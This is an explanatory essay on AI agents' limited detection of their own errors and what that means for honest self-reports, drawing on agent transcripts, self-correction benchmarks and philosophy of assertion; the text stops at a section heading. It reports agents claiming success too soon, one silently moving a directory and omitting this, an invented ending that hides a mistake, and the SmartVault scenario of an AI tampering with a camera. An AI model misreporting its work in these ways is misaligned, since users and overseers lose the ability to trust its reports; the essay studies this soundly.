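# AI agents' limited awareness of their own errors and what it means for self-reporting

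## What an agent must notice before it can report a mistake

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a terminal, a file editor or a web browser. When it finishes, it usually sends its user a self-report, a short message about what it did and how it went. Users would like the self-report to include the agent's mistakes. But even an honest agent can report only the mistakes it has noticed, and a mistake can affect a whole piece of work without the agent noticing it.

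*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent missed its own mistake for many steps. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder in which the program git tracks changes to files. It started in a folder called /app. At step 2 it sent a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent took the blank result for success. At step 6 it sent git commands to set up a branch, got another blank result, and from then on wrote the whole site in /app. Steps 7 to 22 produced no errors. Git reported that the folder was not a repository only at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished files.

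The agent's reading of step 2 was understandable, since `cd` by convention prints nothing when it works. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the command failed without a message, but the version they print suggests a reason. If the search finds no repository, the command becomes a move to the folder the agent is already in, which succeeds and changes nothing, so there would have been no error to report. Step 6 is harder to excuse. Git normally prints a line whether or not it creates a branch, so the lack of output was odd, unless the published account abridges it.

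### The agent, its record and its report

An "agent" is a model together with ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, that connects the model to its tools. The harness in this run was Terminus-2. According to *Terminus-2*, in the documentation for Harbor, the framework that maintains it, the harness gives the model a single tool, a terminal session, and never asks the user for input during a task. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes the loop. The model writes a structured reply containing an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a flag for whether the task is complete. The harness types the commands into the terminal and returns the resulting text to the model as the next observation. Everything the model learns about the state of the files reaches it as text through this channel, and at step 2 it received only a blank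 screen.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of the run, including the model's reasoning, its commands and the results that came back. The outcome is the actual state of the world when the run ends. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

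A user who did not watch the run has the outcome and the self-report, and could in principle read the transcript. In practice, the user relies mostly on the self-report to decide whether to check the work and where to look. In the website example, the pages existed and may well have opened correctly in a browser, but they were in the wrong folder. A user told that the site was finished would have had no particular reason to check where the pages were saved.

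Harness designers guard against agents that stop too early. Terminus-2, for example, ends a run only after the model has declared the task complete in two consecutive turns. This does little to catch a mistake the model hasn't noticed, since the same model answers both times from the same record.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 logged coding sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too soon. This figure covers only misreports that a developer caught and objected to in writing, and the logs cannot show how many others went unnoticed or unchallenged.

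### Kinds of shortfall

A user would want to hear about any way in which the work falls short of what they asked, not only about mistakes. An agent is much more likely to know of some of these shortfalls than others.

A wrong step is an action that does not do what the agent thinks it does, like the failed `cd`. The agent is normally unaware of the mistake, because if it had seen that the step was wrong, it would usually not have taken it or would have undone it. The later steps can all be correct relative to the wrong one, which makes the mistake harder to notice. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, observes that when people follow an inadequate plan exactly, the fault is harder to detect than a slip of the hand and can go unnoticed for long periods. Steps 7 to 22 are an example, since the agent put each page exactly where it meant to.

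An agent can skip work knowingly or unknowingly, and the two look the same to the user. It may decide that a test suite takes too long and leave it out, in which case the decision will often appear in its reasoning. Or it may lose track of a requirement in its instructions, and then it has no decision to remember.

With a shortcut, awareness is the normal case, because the agent substitutes something easier for what the user asked and has to choose the substitute. Another run that Zhao and colleagues describe is a good illustration. The task was to set up a shared directory at /srv/shared with certain access rules. The agent, running on Google's Gemini, tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply that no such program existed. It concluded that it lacked permission to work in /srv, wrote that it would use another location instead, and ended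 up building the directory under its home folder. It knew about the change of place, which it had put in so many words. Some steps later it wrote that it had set up the shared directory, with no mention of where. (This was a working note before a check, not the final report.)

That shortcut rested on an unverified guess that a missing `sudo` meant the agent lacked permission, and the agent shows no awareness of having guessed. A missing `sudo` means only that the program is not installed. At step 2 the agent had joined two commands so that the second, which used `sudo`, would run only if the first, which created /srv/shared, had succeeded. The `sudo` error on the screen therefore implied that the directory now existed. Guesses are difficult for self-reporting. Sometimes the agent's reasoning marks them with a "probably" or a "let me assume", and an honest report can pass the doubt on, but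 the harmful ones tend to be those that the agent never marked. Zhao and colleagues call such an unverified assumption a false premise, and it was the most common cause of failure in their data.

### Detection and disclosure

An agent must recognise a shortfall at some point in the run (detection) before it can tell the user about it (disclosure). Here, "recognise" and "notice" mean that the agent's reasoning or later actions respond to the fact, and imply nothing about consciousness.

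The table illustrates all four combinations with the website run, giving it a different ending for each. The endings are invented, because Zhao and colleagues follow the run to the error at step 23 and do not give the agent's closing message.

| | Reported to the user | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | After the git error the agent works out that it never entered the repository. Its final message states that it wrote the pages in /app, outside the repository. | The agent works this out, creates a fresh repository in /app so that the error goes away, and states in its final message that it has built and committed the site. |
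| Not detected | The agent has noticed nothing, but its final message ends with a general request to check all file locations, which happens to cover the mistake. | The run stops at step 22, before git has returned any error. The final message states that the site is in the repository, and the agent has no information to the contrary. |

An agent that notices a mistake and doesn't report it misleads the user as much as one that never notices, but the two failures call for different remedies. If the agent knew and kept quiet, the problem is in what it has learned to say, which training or instructions might change. If it did not know, telling it to be candid won't help. An observer who compares only the report with the outcome cannot tell which happened. The transcript can help, but not always. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the conversation for 48.17% of the misreports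 in their logs.

In the lower left cell, the user gets a warning to check all file locations. But that warning fits a flawless run just as well, and a user who reads it under every report will stop acting on it. To give a specific report that names the wrong folder, the agent must have noticed the mistake.

Detection also comes in degrees, which the table does not show. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, sorts agents' responses to an earlier failure into missing it, noticing it without repairing it, and repairing it. Another label covers cases where the agent sees a failing test and dismisses the failure as unrelated or as older than its own changes. The dismissal is sometimes correct, so the benchmark checks whether the agent supported it by testing the unmodified code. Similarly, an agent might take the git error at step 23 to mean that nobody had created a repository yet,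 and create one. It would have noticed a symptom but still not know that it had been working in the wrong place for twenty steps.

An agent can notice a mistake too late to repair it and still report it. By step 23, the agent had already done the work in the wrong folder, but it had not yet written its final message, where it could have explained the whole mistake.

### How an agent can come to detect a shortfall

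Environment feedback is a signal from outside the model, such as an error message, a failed test, or a web page that does not load. The git error at step 23 is an example. These signals reach the agent whether or not it has any doubts, and they seem to help. Among the episodes in Tang and colleagues' logs where a repair is visible, agents corrected malformed commands and similar slips without prompting about 20% of the time, against about 3% for misalignments of all kinds. (The paper describes the 20% as a share of all such slips, but its totals only allow the narrower reading.) Tang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the shell, which often exposes such errors at once. But a silent failure, like the one at step 2, produces no signal. The agent also has to interpret the signal correctly, and in the `sudo` run a prompt error message misled it.

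An agent can also look for mistakes by re-reading or testing its work. At step 3, asking the terminal for the current folder would have exposed the mistake before the agent had written any pages. An agent needs no signal to run such a check, but it does need a reason, and an agent that takes the blank result for success has no more reason to check that step than any other. A check also doesn't help if it is based on the same mistaken belief. The agent that moved the shared directory did verify its work at the end, but it listed the access rules on the wrong directory and found them all in place.

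The remaining way for the agent to notice its mistake would be through the model's internal state. As a model produces text, its network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which may carry information that the text does not, such as that the model had weak grounds for a statement. If the activations at step 2 had carried such information, and the model had been able to use it, the agent might have paused over the blank screen without outside prompting. Both conditions are open to doubt, and meeting the first wouldn't guarantee the second, because the network could contain a trace of uncertainty that doesn't affect what the agent writes about itself.

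Human error detection is a loose parallel. For *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes from diaries and sorted them by how people had discovered them. People caught some errors from the action itself, others from its outcome, and others through what she calls limiting functions, where something in the environment prevents the person from continuing. Git's refusal at step 23 is a fair example of a limiting function. It is least clear that language models have a counterpart to the first ability, catching an error from the action itself.

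### What a long run loses

All this assumes that the agent can still see its earlier steps, but during a long run it may not. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a run approaches that limit, the harness has to shorten it, either by cutting old material or by having a model replace the history with a summary, which practitioners call compaction. Terminus-2 compacts the history when free space falls below a threshold. It pauses the run and makes three model calls. The first writes a summary, the second asks questions about what the summary leaves out, and the third answers them from the full history. The agent then continues from the task description, the summary and the answers. Tirmazi, Markelon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that whatever the summary discards no longer reaches the model in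 later steps.

Files on disk survive compaction, since the agent can open them again. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that the information lost is what exists only in the conversation, such as rules the user set at the start. An agent that has lost a rule can break it with no way of noticing. They also tested tool-output pruning, which keeps old commands but replaces their results with a placeholder. In the website run, pruning would keep the `cd` command but remove its blank result, the only record of the command's outcome.

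A summary can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models summarise unfinished runs and let an agent continue from the summary. One fault they found in failed continuations was premature commitment, where the summary presents an unresolved hypothesis as established. For example, "The `cd` printed nothing, so presumably it worked" could become "working inside the repository". If the agent later re-reads its notes for mistakes, it will find a plain statement of fact. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) note in *Beyond Compaction* that such errors cannot be detected from the summary alone.

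Compaction can also make it hard to tell whether an agent failed to detect a mistake or failed to disclose it. Suppose an agent notices at step 40 that it has skipped a requirement and writes that it will come back to it, but a summary at step 60 omits the note. The agent then has no record of the shortfall when it writes its final message, but its failure to report it will look like concealment to anyone who reads the whole transcript.

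## Why an honest report cannot contain more than the agent detects

Suppose an agent's work on a long task has 100 shortfalls and the agent notices 40 of them. If it reports 36 of those to the user, complete honesty would add only the other 4. The remaining 60 would still be missing from the report because the agent doesn't know about them.

In general terms:

share of shortfalls reported = detection rate × disclosure rate

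The detection rate is the share of all shortfalls that the agent notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of noticed shortfalls that it reports. The share of all shortfalls reported is the product of these two rates. Since the disclosure rate cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the detection rate. This calculation leaves out shortfalls that the agent reports without having noticed them, but it could do that only by inventing a fault and happening to be right, which would not be honest reporting.

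Because the two rates multiply, there is more to gain from whichever is further from 1. With detection at 40% and disclosure at 90%, perfect disclosure yields 40 reports, while doubling detection to 80% and leaving disclosure alone yields 72. An agent that noticed 40% and disclosed only 30% would be a different case. It would report 12, and perfect disclosure would more than triple that. (All these rates are invented; real ones have to come from studies of complete runs.)

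A single detection rate also doesn't show which kinds of shortfall the agent notices. Suppose that 30 of the 100 shortfalls are shortcuts, of which the agent notices 27, and 70 are wrong steps, of which it notices 13. The overall rate is still 40%, but about two-thirds of what a fully candid agent reports will be shortcuts. A user may well mistake such a frank list for a complete one.

### False alarms

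The formula counts only real shortfalls, but an agent can also report ones that don't exist. It could reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every step as suspect, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed and psychologists later adopted, treats the two together.

In the theory, each step leaves the agent with some amount of noisy evidence that the step went wrong. The amount follows one bell curve across correct steps and another, shifted towards higher values, across wrong steps. The agent reports a step when the evidence passes some threshold. The hit rate is the share of wrong steps that pass it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that do. The agent's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where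 z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

Take a run of 1,000 steps, 100 of them wrong:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| d′ | about 1.39 | about 1.39 | about 2.20 |
| True reports | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| False reports | 45 | 180 | 45 |
| Share of reports that are true | 47% | 28% | 61% |

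The strict and lenient agents are equally good at telling wrong steps from correct ones and differ only in how much evidence they need before reporting an error. An instruction such as "report anything that might be wrong" moves an agent from the first column towards the second, and the user gets 31 more true reports along with 135 more false ones. That may be worthwhile if a false report takes a minute to dismiss and a missed error wastes a day. But the agent has not become better at noticing errors, which would require a higher d′, as in the last column.

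The share of reports that are true also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, the strict agent makes about 4 true reports and 50 false ones, so about 7% of its reports are true. Agents that make fewer mistakes will therefore send less reliable warnings, unless their sensitivity improves.

The two curves are an idealisation. Some errors leave no evidence, and for these the "wrong" curve matches the "correct" one. With a lower threshold, the agent still flags these errors only as often as it flags correct steps. In this example, that rate rises from one in twenty to one in five.

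### Slips and mistaken beliefs

The failed `cd` in the website run was an error of this kind, since success would have produced the same blank screen. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a formal paper on the limits of evaluating AI systems, represents an agent by a partition, which sorts situations into cells. Two situations share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart, and an honest report from the agent leaves out any difference between them. At step 2, success and failure were in the same cell, as they would have been for any model that could see only the screen.

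Other errors leave evidence, but the agent interprets it with the same beliefs that led to the error. James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes helps here. *Human Error Types*, quoting his 1990 definitions, describes slips and lapses as failures to carry out an intention, through inattention or forgetting, and mistakes as failures of judgement or inference in choosing the goal or the means.

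An agent can in principle find its slips by comparing what it meant to do with what it did, since both are in its transcript. If it writes that it will edit `config.yaml` and then edits `config.yml`, the transcript shows the mismatch. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* also lists omissions after interruptions among Reason's skill-based errors, and an agent can find these the same way. If it plans five steps, stops after step 3 to repair something and resumes at step 5, it can find the skipped step as long as the plan is still in its context window. With a mistake, the plan itself is wrong and the actions match it, so the agent would have to compare the plan with the world to find the error.

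An agent can check its work, but the check may rest on the same mistaken belief as the work, as it did in the shared-directory run. For example, an agent might believe that a data file writes dates with the day first when the file puts the month first. If it writes both its code and its test on that basis, the test passes, and a date such as 04/05 is misread without an error. Only a date such as 04/13, which has no valid day-first reading, would expose the mistake, because the file then contradicts the belief regardless of what the agent thinks of its work.

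Reason adds, in the passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, that even a detected mistake can be debatable, since the ideal plan is not always obvious. An agent reporting on its own work therefore sometimes has no clear line between a mistake and an acceptable choice. If it chose a slow but simple algorithm, for example, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it fell short of the request or met it sensibly.

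### Producing, recognising and explaining a flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may be able to find its own errors even though it failed to avoid them, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, just as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. One of their test tasks, 3-SAT, shows the difference. The model has to choose true or false for each variable in a long formula so that every clause is true. Finding such a choice can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed one clause by clause.

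In this work, which is old by the standards of the field, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3-type models to summarise some aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary contained flaws, and to write a critique naming a flaw. A single model learned all three tasks, so a flaw it could detect in one should have been available to it in the others.

Saunders and colleagues compared the three abilities on one scale. They had the model write two answers to each question, then picked one of the two using either of two methods. The first used the model's own verdict on which answer was more likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, and people judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were. If picking by verdict produces better answers than picking by critique, the model recognises more flaws than it can explain.

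Both methods generally beat choosing an answer at random, so the models could find some of their own flaws. On summarisation, picking by verdict did better than picking by critique, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew larger. Verdicts also did better on 3-SAT, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues had expected that critiques might do better, because the model can raise an objection it has little confidence in and let the judge decide whether it holds.

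One suggested explanation for the gap on summarisation is that the model may have learned to recognise the writing style of particular human summarisers and to guess that some of them make more errors. Such a model could correctly judge that a summary was probably flawed without knowing of any flaw in it. An agent that recognises errors only in this statistical sense has grounds for doubt but no specific error to report.

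This adds a stage to the formula between detection and disclosure. If an agent notices 40 of 100 shortfalls, can name the fault in only 30, and discloses 90% of those, it makes 27 specific reports. For the other 10, it can at best say something like "step 7 looks doubtful", which is still useful because it tells the user where to look.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Greater ability therefore helps a model find errors but also makes its own errors harder to find, so it can raise or lower the ceiling on what an honest report contains. In the 2022 summarisation tests, the models' ability to criticise improved faster than the difficulty of criticism increased, but the researchers saw no strong reason to regard this as a fundamental trend. They were also testing single answers,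 which involve no tool results.

### Knowledge that the agent does not express

A model may carry information about an error that the agent never notices. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) is a philosophy paper on whether an AI agent can believe something against its own assessment of the evidence. It argues that, for current language models, it is hasty to conclude that the agent as a whole is insensitive to an error because its self-assessment misses it. The paper cites experiments in which classifiers trained on a model's internal states identified wrong answers better than the model did when asked.

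If the information exists, one could try to extract it. The best-known statement of that problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building by predicting what the security camera would show under many possible plans, then carrying out one whose predicted video looks good to people. That plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and nobody watching the video could tell.

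In this story the model must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have correctly predicted what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from that knowledge. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the right answer. In those cases an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that has only learned what a person would conclude from the video, so training may produce either.

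Christiano and colleagues count a solution as successful if the model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They don't formally define knowing, but one sign they list is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this helps the model do well on its training objective. The standard therefore covers only what the model knows. If nothing in the website agent's computation tracked the failure of the `cd` command, even a perfect solution would answer yes when asked whether the agent was in the repository, because the model had no better answer.

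Eliciting latent knowledge can therefore add to a report only what the model already has information about, and how much that helps depends on the error. In the run where a missing `sudo` program led the agent to conclude that it lacked permission, the model very probably knew that "command not found" doesn't mean "permission denied" and would have explained this correctly if asked. It failed to apply that knowledge when it mattered, and a pointed question might have brought it out. A question about the blank screen could have helped only by prompting the agent to go and look.

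It is also hard to establish from outside that an agent didn't know something. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves an asymmetry for agents that choose their self-reports strategically. If an agent falsely claims that it can tell two situations apart, an evaluator who can tell them apart can expose the claim by testing the agent on both. But an agent that falsely denies this ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so no test of its behaviour will refute the denial. So when an agent says that it didn't notice an error, behaviour alone can't show that it did, and an investigator would need to examine its reasoning or internal states.

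### Blanket caveats and unchecked work

A report can warn of an error without naming it, so there appear to be two ways around the limit set by what the agent detects. The cruder is a blanket caveat, such as a general request to check all file locations. In signal detection terms, this amounts to setting the threshold at zero, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn in *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, that developers might attach caveats to everything, as companies attach terms of service that almost nobody reads. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly. Occasional caveats also show which statements are unusually uncertain.

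The other way is to list what the agent did not check. An agent can write a specific, true statement such as "I did not confirm that the working folder is inside the repository" without suspecting that the folder is wrong. Its transcript records its own actions, so it only has to notice that it made no such check.

Suppose an agent finishes a run of 1,000 steps that contains 100 errors, none of which it has noticed. It checked 600 of the steps, which contain 20 of the errors, and the other 80 errors are in the 400 steps it left unchecked. The agent cannot name any of the errors, but an honest list of the unchecked steps would include 80 of them. One in five steps on the list is wrong, compared with one in thirty of the steps that are not on it. A list of 400 steps is too long for most readers, so the agent has to group them ("I ran none of the database scripts"), and the warning becomes vaguer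 as the groups grow.

An agent's list of unchecked steps can help, but it can include only the steps the agent recognizes as unchecked. An agent that takes a blank screen for confirmation will leave that step off the list, along with any guesses it never marked as guesses. Ordinary software can find some omissions without any judgement by going through a transcript and recording which files the agent opened and which tests it ran. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents volunteer such facts, for instance that they never read a file they describe.

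### How checking moves the ceiling

An agent's detection rate depends on how hard it looks. The agent that notices 40 of 100 errors as it works could find more by re-reading everything before it reports. Suppose re-reading can reveal 30 of the 60 errors it missed, and each pass catches half of the revealable errors that remain. One pass brings the total to 55, a second brings it to 62 or 63, and further passes bring it closer to 70. If the agent discloses 90% of the errors it detects, the user hears of about 50 after one pass and 56 after two, but never more than 63.

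The last 30 errors come from beliefs the agent still holds each time it rereads its work. To find them, it needs a different kind of check, such as running the program on real data or asking the user what the dates mean. Evans and colleagues argue that follow-up questions can reassure a user about an AI system's answer if the system has a somewhat independent chance of error on each. An agent that has misunderstood the date format lacks that independence, so it will give consistent but wrong answers to repeated questions about the format.

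When an agent fixes some of the errors it notices, the errors that remain are disproportionately ones it didn't notice. If it notices 40 of its 100 errors and corrects 30 of them, 70 errors remain in the finished work, and it knows of 10. It can then report at most 14% of the remaining errors, even though it noticed 40% of the errors it made. So a study that counts errors in finished work will find a lower detection rate than one that counts every error an agent made along the way, even if the agents are identical.

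Reports are also hard to compare when agents put different amounts of effort into checking their work. An agent that re-reads its work twice and repairs nothing may report many errors, while an equally able and honest agent that skips the re-reading reports fewer. A user who judges them by the number of errors reported will wrongly trust the second agent more.

### Whether an agent that never looked is honest

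If the website agent had stopped at step 22, it would presumably have told the user that the site was in the repository, although it had not looked since the blank screen. Whether that report would have been honest depends on what honesty requires of someone making a statement.

The philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation include a minimal rule, not to say what you believe to be false. Evans and colleagues are slightly stricter, defining an honest AI system as one that "avoids asserting anything it does not believe", which also rules out claims it has no belief about either way. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without having run the tests or formed any view on whether they pass would follow Grice's rule but break theirs. The website agent follows both. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict what it does when it acts competently. The agent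 spent sixteen steps building pages and then tried to add them to git, as an agent would if it believed it was in the repository.

That verdict is right that the fault lies in detection, not candour. But a standard based only on belief creates a bad incentive. Evans and colleagues call the problem strategic delusion: if a system has to be honest and also gains from stating a falsehood, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood. Similarly, if training rewards reports of success and punishes lies, an agent could do well on both counts by not looking for its errors.

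Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues prefer to judge a system's statements rather than its beliefs. They would require AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The test depends partly on what information the system had. The website agent saw only a blank screen, which counts in its favour, but it also had a terminal, and one short command would have shown it where it was. If information one command away counts as information the agent had, the statement was negligent.

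The philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule for assertion is stricter than any test of belief. One must assert something only if one knows it. Asserting without knowledge, on his account, is like giving an order without the authority to give it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for the rule, much of which comes from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a flat statement, and a speaker cannot answer it by pointing out that they never claimed to know. Many people also find it improper to state flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however overwhelming the odds. The website agent fails this test, since the site wasn't in the repository and nobody can know what is false. By the same reasoning, an agent whose commands nearly always work should not state flatly that an unchecked one worked, even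 in the cases where it did. (The analogy with lotteries is imperfect, as people do claim to know everyday things on less than certain evidence.)

Many philosophers think the rule is too strong, because someone who makes a false statement on excellent evidence seems to have done nothing wrong. Williamson's defenders reply that such a speaker broke the rule but has an excuse, and critics object that this multiplies the senses in which a statement can be proper. Rival accounts require only that the statement be reasonable to believe, or let the standard vary with what the participants in a conversation need. *No norm of assertion* develops the further objection that statements need no special rule, because making a statement is an action and the ordinary rule that one shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs covers it. On this view, the fault in the website run occurred at step 7, when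 the agent began to build on a belief it had never tested, and any false report at the end is one more consequence.

Even so, the case for the strict rule is strongest for statements like a final report. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, applies the knowledge rule to what she calls tellings, assertions meant to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows. A user who reads "the site is in the repository" instead of checking is relying on the agent to know it. But an agent that is wrong about the site's location cannot follow the rule by trying to, because it would think it knew the location. It can still state its grounds. The website agent did know that "I ran a command to enter the repository, and it printed nothing" was true, and that statement would have given the user a reason to check the folder.

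## Experiments with planted errors and faulty tools

To measure what share of its errors an agent notices, a researcher needs a complete list of those errors, which nobody has for an ordinary run. Researchers can instead plant an error, by writing a wrong step into the agent's work or making a tool return a wrong value, and check whether the agent reacts.

Planting errors also lets researchers show a model the same error twice, once as part of its own work and once as someone else's. If the model catches the error only in someone else's work, it evidently had the knowledge to catch it in its own. A single run in which the model missed the error couldn't show this.

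### The dispute over self-correction

Many researchers have asked models to criticise and revise their own answers, because recognising an error seemed easier than avoiding it. Some reported clear improvements, others none. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, traced much of the disagreement to how the experiments were designed. Some successful methods relied on the correct answer, which a real user would not have. Others started from a needlessly poor first answer, which is easy to improve. Apart from these, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets a model to correct itself on general tasks. Models did better with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or after large-scale training in self-correction.

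In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Kamoi says that detecting errors is the bottleneck in self-correction. The article also describes work by Liangming Pan's group, which found that all six models it tested favoured their own output, and that this bias grew with each round of revision.

### The same error in the model's turn and the user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by changing whose message contained the error. The text a chat model receives marks which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. In one version of each test, Tsui put a wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, the same wrong answer appeared in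 the user's message, and the model replied to it.

The benchmark has three levels. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The middle level has 1,313 school-level word problems, in which GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into a worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. The hardest has 448 mathematics problems, for which Tsui selected solutions containing a language model's own, unplanted mistakes.

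Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 65.2% of the word problems right when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own, a blind spot of 97%. A blind spot of 0 would mean that accuracy was the same whoever made the error.

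Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase (four of them Qwen3 models with that phase switched off), and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy, and its last row gives the result when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the model's own error.

| | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
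| Error in the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The averages combine models with very different recovery rates. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%, although it presumably knows the answers to questions such as 1 + 1.

Some of the gap may come from the set-up. When the error is in the user's message, the model can answer the question afresh, but when the error is in its own reply, it has to interrupt itself. A complete sentence such as "The answer is 3" is also a natural place to stop, and the model does stop there in the example that Tsui prints. In cases like this, the model stops without looking back at its answer, so stopping doesn't mean it judged the answer correct.

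The effect of "Wait" supports that reading. The word cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised average accuracy on the models' own errors by 156%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" adds no information about the question, so the models already had the knowledge they needed.

Adding "Wait" is a less promising remedy than it appears from these numbers, because every item in the benchmark contains an error. After a correct answer, the word might make a model abandon that answer, and Communications of the ACM reports many cases in which models made their answers worse by revising them based on their own feedback. A model that merely objected more often would not have reached so many right answers, but the results don't show how many correct answers the same prompt would lead models to abandon.

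### Why a model might not look back

Tsui attributes this to the training data. The people who write example answers for models, and those who rate answers, prefer polished text without visible mistakes, so the training text rarely shows an author making an error and then correcting it.

To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several public training sets. In the sets used for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. Two large sets of text written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the word problems, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, which suggests that the model had learned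 a habit of checking and not more mathematics. (Its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a little of the narrowing comes from the other side of the ratio.)

Tsui also looked for a cause inside two small models by comparing their activations when the same error was in their own text and when it was in the user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the average difference, towards the state associated with a user's text, raised its accuracy on its own word-problem errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

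Putting the error in the user's message also puts it in an earlier turn, so the experiment can't show whether the model responds to who wrote the error or only to where it appears. Tsui therefore claims only that the role marked in the conversation matters.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working often contains the words that Tsui counted. As a group they had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning those models did better with their own errors than with the user's. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer after 90.8% of the errors planted in its own output, averaged over the three levels. The related DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning phase, did so after 56.7%, or 90.2% with "Wait". Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% with its reasoning phase off to 89.4% with it on.

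The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to agents that run on reasoning models. But reasoning training doesn't always remove the blind spot. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions. Among closed models, Tsui measured 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test can't be run on many other closed models because most providers don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply.

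*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar advantage for reasoning models on failures that were not planted. On 500 mathematics problems, they recovered from 40.8% of the failures in their working, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, ordinary models recovered more often.

A model can give the right final answer without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that large reasoning models often answer correctly even when an injected error has corrupted their written reasoning. Benchmarks that score only the answer count this as success, but a user who relies on the model to report errors would not learn that one had occurred.

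### Rating one's own finished work

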